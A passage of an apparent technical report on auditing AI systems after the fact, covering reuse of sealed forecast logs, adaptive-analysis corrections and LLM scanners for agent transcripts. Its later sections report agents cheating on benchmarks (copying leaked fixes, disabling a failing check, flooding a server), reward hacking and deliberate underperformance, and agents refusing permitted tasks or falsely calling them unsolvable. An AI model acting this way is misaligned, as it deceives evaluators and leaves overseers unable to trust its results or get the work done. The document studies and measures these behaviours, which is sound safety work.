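The same prompt takes 18 fewer bits if the model used to count them is first given a description of the task, but the auditor must fix this description in advance or count its bits too. The detailed definition, which came from a search for the most accurate prompt, had an error rate of 14.1 percent on new examples, compared with 11.2 percent for "Is this hate speech?", despite being 95 bits longer. Madras and colleagues could guarantee only that the short prompt's error rate was below 46.8 percent, because they had just 160 examples to tune it on.

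The penalty for the prompt is valid only if the model has not learned the outcomes. Similarly, Akinwande and colleagues say that their error bounds may not hold if CLIP's training data included the images used to choose the prompts. They could not check this because CLIP's developer had not disclosed the data.

This could badly distort an audit. Suppose a model trained in 2025 has memorized which deadlines slipped. The prompt "Did they miss this deadline?" might take only 30 bits to encode and pick out all 20 misses. Subtracting those 30 bits from the hindsight test's 72 leaves 42, or an e-value of about 4 trillion against a faultless forecaster. The discount is too small because it omits the information about which deadlines slipped, which would otherwise take 75.5 bits to encode but is now in the model's weights.

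The model used to set the discount must also predate the outcomes. If newspapers reported in 2025 that AI forecasters had been overconfident about deadlines, a model trained on those reports might give prompts about deadlines a higher probability, and so a smaller discount, because of those outcomes.

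## Using the same sealed log for years

After a custodian runs a frozen test on a sealed log and publishes the result, other auditors will want to use the same log. Each team can read the earlier results before writing its own test, and the more results it has read, the less sealed the log is for that team.

In the extreme case, a designer asks whether the event in question 1 happened, then asks the same about question 2, and so on. After 100 yes/no answers, the designer knows every outcome in a log of 100 forecasts and can write a perfect hindsight test.

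No custodian would answer such questions, but harmless-looking ones can also leak outcomes. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions, where teams submit answers to hidden questions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits random lists of yes/no answers, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept list beats chance only slightly, but the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, the vote should score about 61 percent on the leaderboard but 50 percent on any other questions. Auditors can do the same by accident if they keep only the groupings of questions that did well on the sealed log and combine them.

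### A price for each answer

The simplest correction is to count the custodian's answers. Suppose the custodian has given k yes/no answers, each stating whether a test raised an alarm, and the next test depends on the sealed outcomes only through those answers. There are 2ᵏ possible series of answers, and the team would have written one particular test after each, so the test it did write is one of at most 2ᵏ, even if nobody lists the others. The auditor therefore applies the previous section's discount for a list of equally weighted tests and divides the chosen test's e-value by 2ᵏ. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove the counterpart for error rates in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If every possible test has a false alarm rate of at most β, the chosen test has a rate of at most 2ᵏ × β.

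The bet on the 100 sealed forecasts turned one dollar into 49. If its designers had seen one earlier answer, the 49 would be halved to 24.5, which is still enough to reject the forecasts at the 5 percent level. If they had seen two, it would fall to about 12, which is not enough. For the designer who extracted all 100 outcomes, the divisor is 2¹⁰⁰, which reduces the hindsight test's 5 × 10²¹ to about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

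The more detail the custodian publishes about a result, the more the next e-value must be reduced. If the custodian publishes how many of the 100 events happened, there are 101 possible answers, so the next e-value must be divided by 101 instead of 2. Publishing the e-value requires the same division, because anyone who knows the bet can work out from an e-value of 49 that 68 events happened. If other teams will use the log later, the custodian should publish only whether each test raised an alarm.

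Teams must also count the results they used indirectly. If the first two results influenced the design of the third test, a team that has read only the third result must still count all three.

#### Cheaper prices for uneventful answers

Most tests of a good forecaster will find nothing, so a "no alarm" answer usually reveals little and can carry a smaller discount. The custodian could announce in advance that each "no alarm" multiplies the next e-value by 0.95 and each alarm multiplies it by 0.05. This discount is valid because the products of these factors, added up over all possible series of k answers, equal (0.95 + 0.05)ᵏ = 1. After two answers without an alarm, the e-value of 49 becomes 44 instead of 12, and after 20 it is still about 18, but a single alarm cuts it from 49 to 2.5.

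Dwork and colleagues use the rarity of alarms differently in a procedure called SparseValidate, which stops answering after a set number of alarms. If the custodian retires the log at the third alarm, the 20 answers before the 21st test can include at most two alarms. That leaves 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible series of answers instead of about a million, so the divisor is 211.

A larger log can support more answers. At the growth rate from the previous section, 1,000 forecasts of 80 percent with a true rate of 70 percent yield about 41 bits of evidence. Rejecting at the 5 percent level leaves about 36 bits, enough for 36 answers that use one bit each. With the unequal bit allowances, they are enough for 100 answers without an alarm and six alarms. A log of 100 such forecasts yields about 4 bits on average, so it can't support even one earlier answer unless the auditor is lucky, as the auditor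 with the 49 was.

### Thresholdout

Analysts often want a number instead of an alarm. *Thresholdout*, also by Dwork and colleagues, provides numbers by comparing the open log with the sealed one. The analyst first defines a quantity between 0 and 1 for every entry, such as 1 for a missed deadline and 0 for anything else. The procedure then works as follows:

1. The custodian sets a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget.
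2. For each query, the program computes the average of the quantity in the open log and in the sealed log.
3. It compares the difference with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the open log's average. The analyst could already compute this, and learns only that the sealed log roughly agrees.
5. If the difference is larger, the program returns the sealed log's average with noise added, and the budget falls by one.
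6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Only questions about patterns that hold in one log but not the other use up the budget, so an analyst can ask a great many questions about patterns that hold in both.

Dwork and colleagues tried this on artificial data, with 10,000 entries each in the open and sealed parts. Every entry had 10,000 random features and a label decided by a coin toss, so no feature could predict it. A simulated analyst picked features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both parts, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier's true accuracy was 50 percent, but it scored over 63 percent on the sealed part because the analyst had already used that part to choose the features. When the analyst could access the sealed part only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared, and the reported accuracy was wrong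 by at most about 4 points, the threshold used. In a second experiment, where 20 features carried a weak signal, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. With a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million sealed entries for a 95 percent chance that the answers to 100 queries are all within 10 percentage points of the truth. Each additional unit of budget requires about 1.4 million more. Thresholdout may still reduce overfitting on a log of 2,000 forecasts, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to a log that small.

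### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy for leaderboards works without adding noise. The organiser shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.05 allows about 20 improvements, however many times the team submits. Because the displayed score can change so few times, there are few possible series of answers, and the counting argument above then limits the error.

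With k submissions and n hidden answers, and leaving out constants, an attacker can push the error of an ordinary leaderboard up to √(k/n), while the Ladder keeps it below (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 4,000 hidden answers, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's possible error by ten and the Ladder's limit by about 1.1.

The method also has to work when nobody is attacking. Blum and Hardt used it to recompute the rankings of a Kaggle contest in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions predicting the quality of photographs. The only change in the final top ten was that sixth and eighth place swapped.

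In an audit, the score would be the size of a fault, so the Ladder would report a new result only when a test found a bigger fault than any before it. That suits a search for the worst fault but not a survey of all of them. Once a test had found that deadline forecasts were 8 points too high, the Ladder would not report a 5-point error in election forecasts. Giving each team or subject its own ladder solves this but requires more log entries. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), M separate accounts need about M/ε³ entries to keep the error in reported scores within ε, ignoring logarithms. If constants are also ignored, keeping that error within 10 points takes 1,000 entries for one account and 10,000 for ten.

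### Noise and max-information

Counting the possible answers works poorly when the answers include random noise, because a noisy answer can take very many values and still reveal little. *Max-information* works for answers with or without noise. It is the number of bits k in the previous section's correction, which divides the significance level by 2ᵏ.

Custodians can limit it through *differential privacy*, a guarantee that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in databases. A procedure has this property with parameter ε if changing any one entry changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. When the entries are independent, Dwork and colleagues show that, apart from a failure probability β, the answers reveal at most

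k = 1.44 × (ε²n/2 + ε × √(n × ln(2/β)/2)) bits.

With n = 10,000 entries, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, this gives k of about 3.1 bits. Rogers and colleagues then replace the significance level α with (α − β)/2ᵏ, so a level of 5 percent becomes 0.04/8.4, or about 0.5 percent. Keeping the correction this small requires a lot of noise. The ε of 0.01 has to cover all the answers together, and even a single count needs noise of around 100 events. Under the strict definition of differential privacy, 100 counts would each need about 100 times as much, which would hide any fault.

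Rogers and colleagues extended the result to *approximate* differential privacy, which tolerates a small probability that the guarantee fails. Under this version, the noise grows only with the square root of the number of answers, so 100 counts need roughly ten times the noise of one. An auditor can therefore run quadratically more tests for the same correction.

This method has two limits on real logs. First, the 3.1 bits assume independent entries. If the outcomes may depend on each other in any way, the available bound is 1.44 × ε × n, or 144 bits, which no test could overcome. Second, the order of the answers matters. Rogers and colleagues construct a case in which a short ordinary answer followed by an approximately private one reveals the entire dataset. A custodian who has published plain alarms for years therefore can't rely on this guarantee after switching to approximately private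 answers.

### How many questions a log can answer

If an analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the number they can answer from a log of n entries grows exponentially with n. If each question may depend on earlier answers, the best computationally efficient methods allow about n² questions, so doubling the length of the log allows four times as many.

Nobody is likely to improve much on this. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that no efficient method can answer more than about n³ such questions accurately. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n². Both proofs assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptography does.

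In the proofs, an analyst knows how the data arises and tries to find out which entries the custodian holds. In Hardt and Ullman's attack, the analyst recovers one entry with about n² questions, excludes it from later questions, and then recovers the next. When only a few entries remain unknown, the analyst asks a question on which the log is unrepresentative, and the custodian gives a wrong answer. The technique comes from digital watermarking, where a film company marks each customer's copy to trace leaks.

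For 2,000 entries, n² is 4 million, far more questions than any audit programme would ask. But the formula leaves out constants, and it allows a fixed error in each answer that may be larger than the fault an auditor is looking for. The limits also describe the worst case, and ordinary auditors are not trying to reconstruct the log.

### Many tests over time

False findings also build up when no team learns from another's results. Suppose 20 teams freeze their tests on the same day, and the custodian runs one every three months for five years. No test depends on an earlier answer, so none needs a discount for leakage. But if the forecasts are right and the tests are independent, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

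Tests on the same log need to be corrected for multiple testing even if they are years apart and come from different people. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* that researchers could otherwise avoid the correction by waiting between tests or by asking colleagues to run some.

*Alpha-spending* fixes a total error rate, such as 5 percent, and gives each test a share of it. If each test gets half of what is left, the first three tests need e-values of 40, 80 and 160, and the tenth needs 20,480. *Alpha-investing*, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, increases the amount left for later tests after every discovery. It aims to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among all findings. This is a weaker goal than avoiding any false finding.

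Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, propose a rule of this kind called e-LOND. The custodian fixes shares γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … that sum to at most 1. Test t counts as a discovery if its e-value is at least 1/αₜ, where

αₜ = α × γₜ × (number of earlier discoveries + 1).

Take α = 0.05 and shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and 1/30. (The general formula is 1/(t(t + 1)), which sums to 1 over an endless series of tests.) In this invented example, five teams fixed their tests before seeing any answers:

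| Test | E-value | Needed without rewards | Needed under e-LOND | Discovery under e-LOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 | 120 | 60 | No |
| 3 | 130 | 240 | 120 | Yes |
| 4 | 20 | 400 | 133 | No |
| 5 | 210 | 600 | 200 | Yes |

With no correction, four of the five tests would reach 20. Without rewards for earlier discoveries, only the first would pass.

To prove this, suppose test t produces a false discovery after D earlier discoveries. The total is then at least D + 1, so this one adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the share of discoveries that are false. Since the test passed, αₜ × eₜ is at least 1, and the addition is therefore at most αₜ × eₜ/(D + 1) = α × γₜ × eₜ. The expected value of eₜ is at most 1 because the null hypothesis is true, so the expected addition is at most α × γₜ. Over all tests, the expected additions sum to at most α.

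The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, so all five can use the same entries. The equivalent rule for p-values with unknown dependence must also divide each αₜ by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is 2.28 at the fifth test.

But each e-value must be valid on its own, and an e-value from a test designed with knowledge of earlier answers is valid only after the auditor discounts it. If the third team had seen the first two answers, its e-value of 130 would fall to 32.5, well short of 120. Auditors of a shared log therefore need both corrections.

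The false discovery rate is also a poor guide to the reliability of any single finding. A team could retest a known fault to get an easy discovery, which would lower the standard of evidence for its next, more doubtful test. The overall share of false findings would stay within the limit, but a finding from the doubtful test would be less reliable than that share suggests. A custodian can prevent this by refusing tests that largely repeat earlier ones.

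### Shared archives as a budget

Thompson and colleagues measured the effect of uncorrected reuse on a collection of brain scans, the Human Connectome Project. They compared 68 measurements of cortical thickness with 182 measures of behaviour, in 12,376 tests. When they corrected for all the tests together, two findings remained. They then treated each behaviour as a separate paper that corrected only for its own 68 tests. This gave 30 or 44 findings, depending on the method, and 29 or 30 papers with a positive result instead of two. The true number of relationships is unknown, but most of the extra findings are probably false.

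When the behaviours were tested in random order, alpha-spending left an average of 0.33 findings and alpha-investing left 0.48, compared with two after a joint correction. Each test used half of the remaining budget, so real effects tested late had little chance of being detected. Thompson and colleagues also propose *alpha-debt*, in which test number i uses a level of 0.05/i. This left an average of 2.77 findings, but the overall false alarm rate keeps rising with more tests, to at most about 26 percent after 100.

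None of these methods meets all three of their aims: rewarding people for sharing data, keeping access open, and holding the false positive rate steady. Open data poses a problem because nobody knows how many unpublished tests people have run. A sealed log restricts access from the start, so its custodian knows exactly how many tests have been run.

Aharoni, Neuvirth and Rosset went further in 2011 with the *quality preserving database*, in which users add enough new data with each test for later users to test with the same power while the overall error rate stays under control. Based on the earlier figure of 25 forecasts per bit, a forecast log would probably need about 25 new sealed forecasts for each yes/no answer, plus any needed to compensate for the growing number of tests.

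### Whether reuse does much harm in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years without most of these precautions, apparently with little damage. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image collection researchers had competed on for a decade. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and those that had gained most on the old set also gained on the new one. If the field had been overfitting to the old set, the latest models' gains should have shrunk on the new one. Accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder. In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting, though Thompson and colleagues note that it did seem to occur on smaller datasets.

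Blum and Hardt had suggested that this might be because people in effect follow the Ladder algorithm when they use the hidden data only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best.

More recent work has mostly shifted to other dangers. *OpenML*, a review of ten years of research on the data-sharing platform of that name, says that reuse might cause overfitting of this kind but that there is no known documented case. It presents large models that have memorised public datasets as a greater concern. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on the public ranking Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors in their scores, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Publishing only the best score is enough to cause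 this bias, even if nobody learns anything from earlier scores.

The reassuring results don't transfer easily to audits. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a model's accuracy is about 0.2 points, and a bias of that size would hardly change a ranking. In a sealed log of 100 forecasts at 80 percent, the standard error is 4 points. A bias of one standard error would raise the false alarm rate of a 5 percent test to about 26 percent. Competitors are also trying to build models that work, whereas auditors look for unusual groups of errors, where chance patterns are most common. For a sealed log with fewer than several thousand relevant entries, it is safer to count every answer against the error budget.

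### A ledger for the archive

The custodian can track both corrections in a ledger. The one below is for a hypothetical archive of several thousand forecasts and uses the simple halving rule for leakage and the e-LOND shares from the earlier example.

| Test | Frozen | Run | Earlier answers used | E-value | After discount | Needed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company deadlines | 2026 | 2026 | 0 | 49 | 49 | 40 | Alarm |
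| Elections | 2026 | 2027 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 60 | No alarm |
| Government deadlines | 2028 | 2028 | 2 | 600 | 150 | 120 | Alarm |
| Product launches | 2029 | 2029 | 3 | 900 | 113 | 133 | No alarm |
| Court cases | 2026 | 2030 | 0 | 210 | 210 | 200 | Alarm |

The product-launch test had the largest e-value but raised no alarm after the discount for the three answers its designers had seen. The test on court cases ran last but needed no discount, because its designers had frozen it before the first answer. Auditors with ideas for several tests should therefore freeze them all at the start, even if the custodian won't run some for years.

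The custodian publishes the last column as the results come in and keeps the e-values private until retiring the log. The ledger should also list tests that crashed or that their designers withdrew. Once the discounts are so large that no plausible fault could overcome them, the custodian can open the log, and designers can read it for ideas to test elsewhere.

If the system is still in use, its new forecasts can make up for the evidence lost to the discount. Earlier answers contain no information about outcomes that had not happened yet, so a test frozen before those outcomes needs no discount on the new entries. The auditor can multiply the test's e-value on the new entries by its discounted e-value on the old ones. In the example where two answers reduced the e-value from 49 to 12, about 50 new forecasts would on average be enough to bring it back to 49.

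For a retired model, this works only if someone has preserved a copy that still runs. Rerunning it on the old questions would not help much, because the custodian's earlier answers have partly revealed their outcomes. It needs new questions whose answers are neither in its training data nor available to look up. These are easier to find for agents, which can attempt newly written tasks, than for a forecaster whose training data ends in 2023. That forecaster's predictions about 2027 would show how well it predicts events in an unfamiliar world, which may differ from how well it forecast in 2023. If no working copy exists, no new entries can be added to the sealed log, so the custodian has to ration answers from the first test onwards.

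## Running a new scanner over old transcripts

An auditor can eventually compare a forecast with its outcome. Most transcripts have no such outcome, so someone has to read what the agent did and judge whether it cheated, refused or broke a rule. In a large archive, a language model usually does this using a *rubric*, a written description of the behaviour and how to classify it. The model and its rubric form a scanner, which is the auditor's new test and makes mistakes of its own.

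### Seven steps

In April 2026, Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and other organisations published a seven-step procedure for building and using scanners. Their example involves AI agents attempting hacking challenges.

1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers wanted to find anything that made the agents' scores misleading.
2. **Prepare a database.** They collected 1,247 complete transcripts from four models and 15 challenges.
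3. **Explore the logs.** The scores were lower than expected. In low-scoring transcripts, the researchers saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous" or give up halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others with different wording.
4. **Refine the question.** They narrowed the question to whether refusals explained the failures, and listed signs of refusal, such as apologies and evasion.
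5. **Develop the scanner.** They wrote a rubric with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent still makes progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). They tried it on ten transcripts, then on ten more. The scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so they clarified the prompt.
6. **Validate the scanner.** They compared its labels with human labels on 400 transcripts.
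7. **Use the results.** They counted refusals for each model. An evaluator could also rerun the tasks that agents refused.

Scanners sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage and explain its reasoning before it gives a grade.

### Validating a revised rubric

The refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998. This score combines *recall*, the share of real cases that the scanner flags, with *precision*, the share of its flags that are real:

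F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts works out to a single mistake. The scanner also chose the right one of the four categories 99 percent of the time. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the human labels came from a member of the research team. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced the score.

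While reviewing the validation results, the researchers noticed that some agents abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal, ran the scanner again and compared its results with the same validation set. The 0.998 therefore applies to the scanner before the revision. Those 400 transcripts had suggested the revision, so scoring the revised scanner on them is a form of data snooping and would probably give too high a score.

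Suppose a scanner makes 12 mistakes on 400 transcripts. Four come from a gap in the rubric's definition that affects one transcript in 100, and the other eight come from oddities of individual transcripts. The auditor rewrites the rubric until the scanner makes no mistakes on those transcripts. On 400 fresh transcripts it would still make about eight, because the rewrite closed the gap but does not cover the oddities of new transcripts.

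A fresh sample gives an unbiased estimate of the revised scanner's error rate. If the scanner made no mistakes on 300 fresh transcripts, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such transcripts was below about 1 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Even reusing the old set would mean relabelling some of it, because the human labels must follow the new definition too.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on transcripts that were not used to refine the rubric. Mohl and colleagues did this in their study of benchmark flaws, freezing their scanners before running them on a separate test set. Most scores were about as high on the test set as on the development set. The GPT-5.4 scanner for access to answers had an F1 of 0.51 on the development set and 0.50 on the test set. The Sonnet 4.6 scanner for guessable tasks fell from 0.78 to 0.54, though both figures come from fewer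 than 80 transcripts. The test scores may be somewhat inflated, because the human graders could see the scanners' output and may have been swayed by it.

### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose an archive holds 100,000 transcripts and agents cheated in 100 of them, or 0.1 percent. A scanner with 90 percent recall flags 90 of those 100. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,900 honest transcripts, that adds 999 false flags, for a total of 1,089. Only about 8 percent of the flags are correct, and the flag rate of 1.09 percent is about eleven times the true rate of cheating.

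The same scanner looks much better when the behaviour is more common:

| True rate | Real cases flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

A validation set can hide this problem if it contains a much larger share of real cases than the archive does. On 200 transcripts with cheating and 200 without, this scanner would produce 180 correct flags and two false ones, for an F1 of 0.94. On the full archive its F1 would be 0.15.

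For existence claims, the false flags only add reading. People can read the 1,089 flagged transcripts far more easily than all 100,000, and would confirm 90 cases. The ten cases that the scanner missed are much harder to find among the 98,911 unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of those would have only about a one in ten chance of including a missed case.

#### Correcting the rate

To estimate the true rate, the auditor can correct for the scanner's known errors. Let r be the true rate, s the recall and f the false positive rate, meaning the share of honest transcripts that the scanner flags. The flag rate q is then

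q = s × r + f × (1 − r), so r = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, r = (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate.

This works only if the auditor knows f very precisely. If a validation study put the false positive rate at 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the estimate would be 0.21 percent, twice the true rate. If the study put it at 1.1 percent, the estimate would be negative. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 honest transcripts with human labels. An error in recall matters much less here. Using s = 0.8 would give an estimate of 0.11 percent.

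### Combining scanner labels with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates a rate without separate figures for recall and false positives. The scanner labels every transcript, and people label a random sample. The auditor measures how far the scanner's labels are from the human ones in the sample, and adjusts the flag rate for the whole archive by that amount:

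estimated rate = flag rate in the archive + average of (human label − scanner label) in the sample.

Each label is 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it is not. Suppose a scanner flags 1,540 of 10,000 transcripts, or 15.4 percent, and people label a random 500:

| | Human says yes | Human says no |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner flags | 54 | 22 |
| Scanner does not flag | 6 | 418 |

In the sample, the scanner has 22 false flags and six misses, so the average difference is (6 − 22)/500 = −3.2 percentage points. The estimate is 15.4 − 3.2 = 12.2 percent.

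The human labels alone would give 60/500 = 12 percent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Adding the scanner reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points, which would otherwise take about 860 human labels. The scanner can be biased, because the human-labeled sample corrects its average error. But the human labels must be correct, and the sample must be random and separate from the transcripts used to write the rubric.

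When the behaviour is rare, the basic method can be less precise than using human labels alone. In the archive of 100,000, scanner and human would disagree on about 1 percent of transcripts, almost always because of a false flag, while real cases make up only 0.1 percent. These disagreements would roughly triple the standard error. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by weighting the scanner's labels by how useful they are. Here the best weight would be about 0.08, and the scanner would reduce the human labelling needed by only about 7 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) draws on both prediction-powered inference and the correction formula above, which comes from medical screening.

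### What rescans have found

In CAISI's December 2025 review of cheating, the search tool gave three reviewer models the transcript, the task's score, a rubric and information about the intended solution. CAISI says this made the reviews more reliable. The rubric listed the known ways to cheat on each benchmark and had an "other" category for new ones.

Besides the Cybench cases, the tool found cheating on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Each model had one attempt at each of 498 tasks. OpenAI's o3 solved two after reading a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. In one of these, it disabled the check that was failing. On CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software vulnerabilities, GPT-4o had to craft a request that would trap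 a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding.

These findings show only that cheating occurred, and the hand-checked counts are minimums for those runs. CAISI also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model it tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded.

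One of CAISI's searches was a retroactive audit in the narrowest sense. After other users of SWE-bench Verified reported that agents could read future fixes in a project's version history, CAISI searched its old logs for this. It found Anthropic's Opus 4 looking at later changes, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. Mohl and colleagues later found a case in their own transcripts where Sonnet 4.6 did find the fix in the history and copied it, including its explanatory comment.

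Rescans also find faults in the evaluations themselves. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 agent attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, then scanned 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks with a log-analysis tool called Docent. The scan showed that the official agent for τ-Bench Airline came with worked examples that included actual test questions. The researchers had to discard their runs with this agent, which had cost about $1,000. They also report eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent came across the official answer online. In two of the published examples, the agent found the answer but did not use it, so audits need to count finding the answer separately from cheating.

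Anyone can open the file and confirm that the test questions leaked. A single transcript is enough to prove the AgentHarm flaw, where error messages showed agents a path containing the word "benchmark". But finding out whether the path made the agents behave better would take new runs with the path hidden.

A scanner that reads one transcript at a time can't find a problem that is visible only across several, such as a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking requests. DebugML presents Meerkat, a tool that groups similar transcripts and then searches the promising groups. Meerkat found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

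### Flag rates in published studies

On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues' scanner flagged a violated instruction in 67 percent of failed attempts. People checked 49 of the scanner's flags for violated instructions and agreed with 87 percent of them. If that precision also holds for the failed attempts, the scanner caught a real violation in about 58 percent of them. The researchers did not measure recall, because finding missed cases in long transcripts is much harder than checking flags, so 58 percent is a rough minimum and the true rate could be considerably higher.

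Counts can be accurate without measuring a rate. METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts for testing scanners. METR searched its existing runs for unusual scores and suspicious keywords, used models to help classify transcripts, and reviewed every suspected case by hand. It found 103 natural examples of *reward hacking*, in which an agent bypasses or ignores a task's constraints. METR also instructed models to misbehave in another 1,505 runs.

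The 103 confirmed reward hacks are 0.9 percent of the 10,919 runs, but this doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because METR says that the way it selected runs makes the frequencies in MALT meaningless as base rates. METR also did not review 8,229 of the runs, which it presumes to be harmless. It estimates that 6 percent of these are mislabeled, which would be about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of confirmed reward hacks.

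In MALT, the best scanners caught 80 to 90 percent of the bad runs while flagging 5 percent of the harmless ones. In the archive of 100,000, a scanner like this would catch 80 to 90 of the 100 bad runs and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones. METR also found that scanners needed the agent's reasoning to detect deliberate underperformance, but that having the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking. An old log without reasoning may therefore be usable for detecting reward hacking but not deliberate underperformance.

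Mohl and colleagues come closest to estimating true rates. They used scanners to search for four flaws in benchmarks, and people graded 742 of the test transcripts. Real flaws were rare, so the researchers aimed to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. They weighted each graded transcript by the number of transcripts it represented.

An invented benchmark shows why the weights matter. The scanner flags 50 transcripts and leaves 400 unflagged. People grade 25 from each group and find flaws in 15 of the flagged transcripts and one of the unflagged.

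| | Graded | Flawed | Weight | Estimated flawed in the full group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 15 | 50/25 = 2 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 1 | 400/25 = 16 | 16 |

Weighting lowers the estimated rate from 16/50, or 32 percent, to 46/450, or about 10 percent. It also lowers recall from 15/16, or 94 percent, to 30/46, or 65 percent. The weighted rate is fragile because a single unflagged transcript accounts for 16 of the 46.

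After this weighting, the F1 scores of the study's individual scanners ranged from 0.14 to 0.74. The GPT-5.4 scanner for broken tools had a recall of 74 percent, but only 16 percent of its flags were real. Some false flags came from missing context. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, deliberately leaves software packages for the agent to install, and the scanner often flagged the resulting difficulties as faults. The human-verified rates are estimates for particular benchmarks and models, and the study's flag rates are not a substitute for them.

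### Comparing rates from different scanner versions

Suppose a company scanned its 2024 transcripts with a scanner that had 60 percent recall and a false positive rate of 1 percent. In 2026 it uses a better one, with 90 percent recall but a false positive rate of 3 percent. If agents break a rule in 5 percent of transcripts in both years, the flag rates are

- 2024, old scanner: 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 4.0 percent;
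- 2026, new scanner: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.4 percent.

Violations seem to have almost doubled, although the agents haven't changed. Running the new scanner on the 2024 transcripts would give 7.4 percent for that year too. The company can do this only if it kept the transcripts, not just the old scanner's labels.

A new rubric or prompt can have the same effect as a new model. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the entire scanner whenever the model changes. The choice of model mattered when Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a scanner for answers that do not follow from an AI system's stated reasoning. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scanner missed many of the subtler cases. Santano switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and used it for every reported result, so that all the rates came from one scanner.

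A single scanner can make different errors on different transcripts. Santano's scanner had an overall recall of 71 percent on 60 labelled transcripts, but it missed all five in which the reasoning contradicted itself. Its flag rates for three AI models ranged from 0 to 26 percent across the tests. The highest rate was for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose logs contained only summaries of its reasoning, so some of its apparent inconsistencies may have come from what the summaries left out.

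If the 2024 transcripts lack the agents' reasoning, the new scanner's recall on them might be only 60 percent. Its flag rate would then be 5.9 percent for 2024 and 7.4 percent for 2026, and violations would still seem to have increased. The auditor needs human labels from both periods to correct each rate separately. With the 2024 figures, the correction gives (0.0585 − 0.03) / (0.6 − 0.03) = 0.05, the true rate.

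#### Detecting a change in the scanner

A scanner can also change without its user's knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in live monitoring, where a company may mistake a change in the judge model for a change in its product. Li's solution is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples, called *anchors*. Since the anchors never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

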